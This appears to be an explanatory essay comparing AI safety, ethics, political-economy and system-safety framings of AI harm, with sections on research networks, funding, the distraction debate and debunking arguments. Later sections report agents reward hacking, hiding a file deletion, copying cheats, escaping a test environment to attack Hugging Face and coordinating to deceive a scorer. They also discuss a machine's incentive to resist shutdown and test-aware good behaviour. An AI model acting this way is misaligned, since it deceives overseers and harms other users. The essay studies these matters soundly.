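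Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime. It assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would reoffend. The program is equally accurate for both groups on two measures: it flags 80% of the people who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags would reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%), a fourfold difference. Unless the program makes no mistakes, the developers can make these rates equal only by making the groups unequal on one of the other two measures.

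AI ethics researchers want the people affected by AI systems to help decide which kind of fairness matters most, because calculation can't settle that question. Some conclude that certain systems, such as police facial recognition, shouldn't exist no matter how accurate they become.

### Who owns the system and who works for it

Political economists study who owns a technology, who profits from it and who loses power. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, takes this approach to AI. On this view, the decisive event in the hospital case came before the death, when managers decided, without asking the nurses, to buy a product that let the hospital employ fewer of them. The institute treats workers as experts on the technology in their own workplaces, and gives nurses' say over AI in patient care as an example.

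Remedies that fit this diagnosis include minimum staffing laws, a union's right to bargain over software, and contracts that let a hospital leave its supplier. A more accurate system wouldn't resolve the complaint, because managers would still decide alone how to use the savings. Wiener worried similarly about the owners of automatic factories.

The AI Now Institute applies the same reasoning to predictions of AGI. It argues that the companies that already control the computing power and data gain when people believe AGI is near, because this attracts investment and makes resistance seem pointless. The institute cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. It also criticises Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for dismissing the harm data centres do to the climate. Schmidt thought people weren't set up to cooperate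 on climate change and AGI had a better chance of solving it. The institute replies that this leaves out most of the work of solving it, such as winning political support and rehousing people who lose their homes.

The institute thinks warnings about extinction have much the same effect as the advertising, since both make AI sound all-powerful. It also complains that these warnings have reduced policy debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

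In 2025 the institute added that the companies were exaggerating what their systems could do. Progress since then has badly weakened that point, but the argument about power doesn't depend on it, because a company has more power over nurses if its software really can replace them.

### Accidents that no single part explains

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, which includes managers and regulators as well as machines. She and Clark Turner studied the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. An earlier model had one of the same software errors but hurt nobody, because it also had physical safety locks. The manufacturer left those locks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. Operators saw so many obscure error messages that they got used to pressing a key to continue. When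 a hospital in Texas asked about other overdoses, the manufacturer said it knew of none, although patients elsewhere had already been hurt.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson treats an organisation as layers of control, in which each layer gives instructions to the one below and needs reports back on whether they are working. Accidents happen when the instructions are wrong or the reports don't arrive, so correcting a line of code may leave most of the causes in place. Leveson takes the idea of feedback that the cyberneticians used and applies it to the company and its regulator as well as the machine. AI safety could also have inherited this way of analysing organisations from cybernetics.

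In the hospital, managers set staffing levels from the predictions but never hear about patients who nearly died. The form discourages nurses from overruling the system. The developer built the system to predict illness and doesn't know that managers are using it to cut staff. Leveson's approach makes the people who run the organisation responsible for repairing these connections. They could collect reports of near misses, set a minimum number of nurses regardless of the predictions, and repeat the safety checks whenever someone uses the software for a new purpose.

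Within AI research, the closest parallel is probably work on robots and vehicles that operate around people. Andrus and colleagues say this work focuses on accidents and inherited mathematical guarantees and physical backups from fields such as aerospace. An alignment researcher could object that such methods assume no part of the system will work to defeat the controls. Unlike a radiation machine, a sufficiently capable AI system might learn which reports its managers read.

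### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding people's influence over the systems that run society. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state that depends on its citizens' work, taxes and military service has reasons to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if its leaders are selfish. Those reasons weaken if AI does the work and the fighting, and the state gets its revenue from the companies that own the AI.

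*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques scenarios in which institutions slowly drift away from serving human interests and nobody can effectively reverse the process. This drift requires neither a machine rebellion nor a single breakthrough. The paper also points out that these scenarios all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause or a collapse in investment would give people time to notice what they were losing.

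Seen this way, the death on the ward is an early symptom. After ten more years of similar purchases, each sensible by itself, few nurses remember how to run a ward without the software, and inspectors use its predictions to decide whether the hospital is safe. One hospital can't solve the problem, because keeping more staff would raise its costs above its competitors'. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore calls for more research and data, comprehensive regulation, international coordination, and ways to strengthen people's influence as well as limit AI's.

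| Framing | What went wrong | Who must act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system predicted transfers instead of illness | Developers | A better measure of illness and better tests |
| AI ethics | Patients who spoke little English bore the errors | The developer, the hospital and regulators | Published error rates, a right to challenge, a say for patients |
| Political economy | Managers used the software to cut staff | Workers, unions and lawmakers | Bargaining rights and staffing laws |
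| System safety | Warnings never reached the people in charge | Whoever runs the organisation | Near-miss reports, a fixed minimum of nurses, new checks for new uses |
| Gradual loss of influence | Hospitals came to depend on software they could not do without | Governments acting together | Limits on AI's influence and protection for human skills |

A hospital could adopt several of these remedies at once. A legal minimum number of nurses would help on three of the five accounts. But the remedies can also conflict, because a more accurate system gives managers a better excuse to dismiss more nurses. Someone who considers only alignment would call that system an improvement, while a union might oppose it more strongly than the faulty one.

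Unlike its rivals, the theory of gradual loss keeps Bostrom's concern with existential catastrophe while locating the danger in institutions rather than a rogue machine. Its existence is some evidence that the older framing did not prevent people who worry about extinction from thinking about economies and governments.

### How separate are the camps?

People who say that AI safety pushed other work aside often combine three claims. They say that safety and ethics researchers form separate camps, that safety gets more money or political attention, and that it grew at the expense of ethics. Each claim could be true without the others.

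Roytburg and Miller provide the best evidence of separation between safety and ethics research. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including the main ones on machine learning and language processing and three that specialise in ethics, fairness or security. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then studied collaboration among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

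Their finding that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp comes from this network. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation has no category for people who do both kinds of work. Since about half of the researchers had done both, the 83.1% figure probably either leaves them out or assigns each to a camp, which exaggerates the division.

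The study also found that the links between the camps depend on a few people, but only slightly more than they would if the safety and ethics labels were random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%, because any scientific network depends on its busiest members.

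Another of their tests shows more clearly that the camps are far apart. They found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected by at most five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

Co-authorship is also a narrow measure, since people can read and use work by researchers they never meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked instead at the content of papers, comparing 1,770 on ethics with 1,780 on safety. The ethics papers were all those from two conferences since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of the two then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and remedies.

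Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one camp's papers. Ethics papers covered the environment, management by algorithm and the lack of any way to appeal against automated decisions, while safety papers covered machines that improve themselves and machines that secretly cooperate. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects, but safety researchers almost never did. Where both camps wanted AI systems to be explainable, ethics researchers wanted somebody to be able to answer for failures, while safety researchers wanted to prevent them.

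Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both camps study seven of the same kinds of risk, including misleading benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse, and at least five of the same kinds of remedy. The wording of the abstracts suggests that the camps have been growing more alike, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers rather than the reverse. If safety were absorbing ethics, one would expect the opposite. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound similar.

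In *AI Safety for Everyone*, the same two researchers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), had already challenged the idea that safety research is mostly about extinction. They searched two large databases in November 2023 and followed references from eleven influential papers. They narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers and sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled training examples. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and they cite Leveson as part of it.

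This finding depends on what the review searched for and where. The search terms included every word beginning with "robust", which brings in engineers who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. It is good evidence that plenty of practical safety research exists, but little evidence of what the best-known safety organisations and their donors care about.

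| Study | Papers | How it chose them | Main finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | Keywords, then a language model, at twelve conferences | Most collaborations stay within one camp | Treats co-authorship as contact |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,550 | Two ethics conferences; safety organisations and an earlier collection | Different emphases with substantial overlap | One person sorted titles and abstracts |
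| *AI Safety for Everyone* | 383 | Database search and references | Most safety papers concern ordinary faults | Leaves out the field's main forums |

Differences in method may divide the camps as much as differences in belief. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers and found that those with technical backgrounds worked across disciplines less often and tended to value research on human subjects less. It recruited mainly through a conference that tries to bring safety and ethics together, so its respondents were probably more open to the other side than most researchers are.

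### Who gets more money and attention

None of these studies measured funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this and suggest that funding may be a main cause of the hostility. The gifts to AI safety are large, but in November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying how quickly they would spend it. Nobody seems to have measured both sides' funding in the same way, so the claim that safety gets more is plausible but unproven.

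The record on policy is mixed. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) contrasts two American documents that both promise safety. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety meant protection from discrimination and other harms during normal use. In California's bill SB 1047, it meant preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang thinks such a loose word lets people who disagree about its meaning cooperate, but can also hide whose safety is at stake.

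California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed several bills on deepfakes, which suited those worried about present harms. A year later he signed a narrower law on the most advanced models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Roytburg and Miller think the main international reports on AI safety neglect bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics ignores long-term catastrophe.

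The unequal attention to different harms is clearest in companies' own rules. *Whose Safety?* found that most of the leading companies' safety frameworks require action against biological weapons but not against racial discrimination.

### Did safety grow at the expense of ethics?

A field's share of research can shrink even as the field grows. If the number of ethics papers rises from 300 to 600 while the number of safety papers rises from 100 to 900, ethics falls from 75% of the total to 40%. To show that safety displaced ethics, a critic would need evidence that ethics would have grown more if safety had grown less.

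In 2023 many critics argued that talk of future AI catastrophe distracted from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The British House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article adds an objection from the global South, where people may already be suffering from the mining, labour and misinformation that wealthy countries overlook while they discuss the future of humanity.

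Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the complaint as a formal argument so that they could test each step. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and shifts companies' public statements and politicians' bills towards the future. They then reason that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

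They find little evidence for any of the four steps. They think that ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than warnings about extinction do, and that executives were already powerful. They also cite earlier research that found steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations working on it. For instance, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023, raising its annual support by about two-thirds.

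The paper has a co-author who works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but its critics have interests too. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also argued that speculation about the future should not crowd out present problems, and Meta stood to lose from strict rules on advanced models.

The paper is too quick to dismiss the link with investment. Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind and OpenAI get started years before ChatGPT. That supports the AI Now Institute's suspicion that frightening people about a technology can also advertise it. But a company can attract investment without taking anything from researchers who study discrimination.

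### An experiment on distraction

AI safety's defenders reply that attention isn't a fixed sum, because worrying about one danger from AI may make people more alert to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

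The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people still considered more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms.

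In the second experiment, however, reading about extinction lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the earlier one was probably due to chance.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the simplest version of the complaint. But the study measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines in 2024, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. People also rated each danger separately, so they didn't have to trade one off against the other, as a minister with limited time does.

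Attention to present harms may help people who worry about extinction more than attention to extinction helps people who worry about present harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms such as disruption to jobs.

Whether AI safety pushed aside other framings of harm probably depends on what their proponents were competing for. This seems least likely to have happened with philanthropic money, because many of AI safety's largest donors are effective altruists or close to the movement. Without AI safety, they might have spent the money on malaria nets or preventing pandemics, and there is little reason to think they would have given it to researchers who study discrimination.

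Politicians, journalists and companies' testing teams are different because they have limited time and would have dealt with AI anyway. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some such trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms might want a company to focus on removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that would achieve nothing. Researchers could look for displacement by comparing parliamentary committees' agendas, or the hours companies' testers spent on each kind of harm, before and after the 2023 warnings. The agendas are mostly public, but the companies would have to release their own records.

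## Whether an idea's origin counts against it

Critics who think AI safety has drawn attention to the wrong dangers often use the field's history as an argument. They point out that several of its founders belonged to a mailing list whose members signed up to have their brains frozen, and ask why a government should listen to such people. Defenders reply that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the fallacy in a 1934 logic textbook. If a drunk in a bar tells a man that his house is on fire, the man should still go home and look, because whether the house is burning doesn't depend on who reports it.

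If a drunk tells a man that his house is on fire, the man can go and look. Nobody can yet look at a superintelligence, so people have to decide how far to trust whoever makes claims about one. If the drunk tells every customer in the bar that their house is on fire, his warning might still be true, but it gives nobody a reason to think so. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. If a group would have believed a claim whether or not it was true, its belief is no evidence for the claim.

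### What a belief is worth as evidence

An outsider might give a claim about future machines a 10% chance of being true before learning what a group of futurists thinks. Of 100 such claims, ten would be true. If the group loves dramatic predictions and accepts 60% of them whether or not they are true, it will accept six true claims and 54 false ones. Only 10% of the claims it accepts are true, so the group's acceptance of a claim gives the outsider no reason to change the original estimate.

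If the group instead accepts 60% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones, it accepts six true claims and 18 false ones, and the outsider's estimate rises to 25%. Three-quarters of the claims it accepts are still false, but its opinion is useful because it is three times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one.

A successful debunking argument only returns the outsider's estimate to 10%, though critics sometimes assume it reduces the estimate to zero. To lower it below 10%, they would have to show that the group is more likely to believe such claims when they are false than when they are true.

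Yudkowsky's history gives the debunkers some support. He thought superintelligence would decide humanity's future both when he expected it to be good and after he came to fear it. A belief that survives such a reversal may not depend much on evidence. But after years of objections from Bostrom and others, he gave up the belief that intelligence brings goodness. Some of a person's beliefs can respond to evidence much more than others, so a critic has to debunk each one separately.

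Debunking also works only against testimony, because once somebody gives an argument, other people can check it. For example, Burden et al. describe a result by Soares and colleagues about a machine with an off switch. Suppose the machine expects ten points for doing its task. If being switched off is worth five points, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch, and if it is worth 15, it has a reason to make them press it. Setting the value at exactly ten makes the two outcomes equal, but it also gives the machine a reason to be reckless. The machine could take a gamble with an even chance of 20 points or none, and get itself switched off for ten points whenever it lost, which would average 15 points.

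Anyone can check this arithmetic without knowing where Soares works. They can also reject the premise that an advanced machine would add up points like this, and Burden et al. note that people don't obviously do so. Either way, they are judging a claim about machines rather than the people who worry about them.

An idea's origin can still affect which arguments people make about it. A group that expects a conclusion will look harder for reasons to accept it, and its donors may fund that search. If a reader finds ten careful arguments for a danger and only one against it, the imbalance may mostly reflect who had time to write.

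### Counting witnesses

Independent witnesses can make up for one unreliable group. A witness who is three times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to 25% by accepting it. A second, equally reliable and independent witness raises it to 50%, and a third to 75%. But a second witness who only repeats the first adds nothing. If the second copies the first witness half the time and thinks independently the other half, the estimate rises only to about 31%.

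Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors by improving their machines. Transhumanism could not have influenced him, but he had no computer to examine and was extending Darwin's theory of evolution, then four years old, by analogy. He would probably have written the same thing even if thinking machines were impossible, so his opinion is weak evidence that they are dangerous.

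Alan Turing knew far more about computers than Samuel Butler did, but in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. He defended conjecture as a guide to research, provided that people kept it apart from proved facts. His views weren't entirely independent of Butler's, since he mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he predicted in 1951 that machines would take control.

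Butler and Turing therefore show that someone can fear intelligent machines without being a transhumanist, but they are much weaker evidence that the fear is justified. The astronomer Martin Rees later placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Burden et al. think his scepticism was reasonable, because the idea of the Singularity then had neither a formal theory nor observations to support it.

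Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are better placed to judge. They helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, came from university research rather than the Extropians or LessWrong, and began warning prominently about extinction in 2023. But they had encountered the idea before. In 2015 the *New Yorker* described a conversation between Hinton and Bostrom about the dangers of AI. In 2019 Bengio joined an online debate in which Stuart Russell defended the argument that a machine would resist being switched off. By then *Superintelligence* was so widely publicized that few leading AI researchers can have missed its thesis.

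Hinton and Bengio probably got the idea that AI is dangerous from other people, but they could still assess it for themselves. Both knew of the argument for years before they raised the alarm, and both changed their minds after language models improved faster than they had expected, which suggests they were responding to evidence. They also had a reason to resist the conclusion, because it reflected badly on their life's work.

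The count also has to include experts who disagree, such as Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio and has repeatedly dismissed the danger. If his opinion counts against the claim as strongly as each of theirs counts for it, the three together raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to 25%, the same as one supporting opinion would alone. Nobody knows how strongly each opinion should count. But the opinions of famous researchers can't settle the matter when equally famous researchers disagree, and some of the field's claims no longer depend on anyone's reputation.

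### Machines that exploit their instructions

Wiener feared a machine that would raise its score in ways that harm its owners. AI researchers call this reward hacking and can now measure how often it happens. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI evaluation company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

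In December 2026, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the nearly eightyfold gap between the best and worst is too large to be noise.

Gray Swan has interests of its own. It pays for the public tests but sells private ones to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models hold the first four places in the ranking. Gray Swan also keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this prevents outsiders from repeating the tests exactly. These are good reasons to want a second source for the ranking. The basic claim that machines cheat already has a second source. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model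 evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

Experiments can also show what causes the cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result later. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what other agents had done. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

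Vaid's agents are an example of the problem Wiener described, even if they were only following their instructions. Passing the tests was what counted, but the tests were only a proxy for working software.

This evidence strongly supports the claim that machines exploit badly stated goals. It doesn't show that they will cause a catastrophe by doing so, and it counts against the expectation that cheating will grow steadily worse as machines improve. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so developers seem able to reduce the behaviour. But a model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them would also score low, and even a low rate may still be worrying when developers run many agents. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages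 as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Vaid also found that cheating spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The field's older thought experiments rarely considered this kind of spread, and the paperclip factory and the literal-minded genie each involve only one machine with one goal.

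### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's argument that machines would design better machines is harder to test, because the best evidence is inside private companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration.

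METR is quite uncertain about the headline figure and wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it might help competitors, so readers have to take some of the conclusion on trust.

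Other reports soon repeated the finding or built on it. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted material, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They named METR's report as their biggest single source of evidence, and Cotra thanked two of them for comments. The original report and these three all rely on one measurement, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

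The debunking argument is fairly weak here, even though many of these people belong to the community that always expected such a result. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to so much acceleration by November 2026. The forecasters changed their minds because the result surprised them. METR also publishes findings that don't suit a dramatic story. It asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

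The evidence supports one part of Good's argument, that machines can help to improve machines. It doesn't yet establish an intelligence explosion, which would require the speed-up to keep growing. Lifland and colleagues considered a case in which AI had raised the pace to 1.2 times normal in May and 1.7 times in November. Two points six months apart can't show whether the rise will continue, and the poor results on judgement are one reason it might not. Since a wrong guess could do great harm, governments may have to act before they know whether the rise will continue.

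### A value nobody can measure

Bostrom's claim that delay wastes an astronomical number of future lives rests partly on facts people can check, such as the number of stars. It also depends on whether it would be good to fill the space around those stars with posthumans, and two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about that. A poll could show how many people want such a future but not whether it would be good, because a majority can want something bad.

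A critic might therefore expect the debunking argument to work best here. The people who most value a posthuman future are largely people who already dreamed of long life and space travel. If they were mistaken, no experiment could have corrected them, so their enthusiasm is very weak evidence that such a future would be good.

The same reasoning also counts against their opponents. People who want humanity to stay roughly as it is may want this because they grew up human among other humans. The philosopher Sharon Street made a much more general version of the argument in 2006. She argued that evolution gave people values that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these matched a moral truth independent of anyone's attitudes. If her argument discredits a wish to settle the galaxy, it may also discredit a parent's belief that their child's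 life matters. A critic who wants to debunk only the transhumanists has to explain why transhumanist values are less trustworthy than everyone else's.

People can still argue about values by looking for contradictions, testing principles on hard cases and asking whether others reach the same view. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher who had no part in the Extropian movement, compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between these two outcomes was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation might otherwise last a very long time. His argument gives some independent support to the idea that a long future matters, but not to the idea that the people in it should be posthuman.

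### Pedigree in public argument

Public arguments about AI often mix claims of these different kinds. A good example is Maréchal's Tech Policy Press essay on "the cult of AI", *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026). Maréchal uses Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL label to argue that strange beliefs once confined to the fringes now guide enormous investments. Maréchal had thought these ideas too absurd to debate, but took them seriously in 2025 because people who held them had gained power.

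| Maréchal's point | Kind of argument | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's appeal to investors relies on the claim that AGI is close | Evidence | The prospectus it gave investors |
| Elon Musk uses his wealth and power to damage public institutions | Evidence | Spending records and the effects of official decisions |
| Politicians treat AI's vast effects as settled, so that people can only adapt | Evidence | What AI systems do, and how far laws have changed earlier technologies |
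| Belief in AGI belongs to a "cult" with transhumanist roots | Pedigree | Nothing that would show whether AGI is possible or dangerous |
| Believers hope to become posthuman | Pedigree, and sometimes motive | Their own writings, one person at a time |

The points about money and power don't depend on any link to transhumanism, and the points about where the ideas came from do little to show that the forecasts are false. Maréchal also describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent" beings, which makes the idea easier to dismiss. Good's ultraintelligent machine didn't have to be any of these, and the agents that cheat in Gray Swan's tests aren't omniscient.

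Maréchal's point about posthuman hopes matters more when someone asks for power. A voter can judge a measurement of cheating without knowing what the engineer hopes for. But if the head of a company wants the public to trust him with superintelligence, what he hopes to do with it is relevant. If he thinks humanity should give way to machines, that is a strong reason not to give him control, even if all his forecasts are correct.

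People who defend the field also appeal to pedigree. Histories of AI safety often begin with Turing, and campaigners usually mention Hinton's Nobel Prize when they cite him. A claim's truth doesn't depend on who made it, so this argument has the same limits as dismissing a claim because of its embarrassing origins.

### Where origins matter most

The origins of a field's ideas influence what it studies more than whether its findings are true, because evidence can correct a wrong answer only if somebody has asked the question. If AI agents never cheated, tests for cheating would have shown it, whatever the testers had read when they were young. But those tests can't reveal that the same agents have made a clerk's job worse, because nobody designed them to look for that.

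METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how quickly AI was improving AI, the main concern for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion. Researchers who began from Wiener's worry about automatic factories might have spent that time counting how many people the company's customers had laid off. Both studies could be accurate, but a minister who received only METR's would learn nothing about the layoffs.

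The questions researchers choose to study can change. Gray Swan now lists bias and data protection among its nine areas of risk, alongside biological weapons and loss of control. But researchers can't find everything they have neglected by checking their existing results more carefully, because even a sound study doesn't show which other studies are missing. They need people with different concerns to help choose what to measure.
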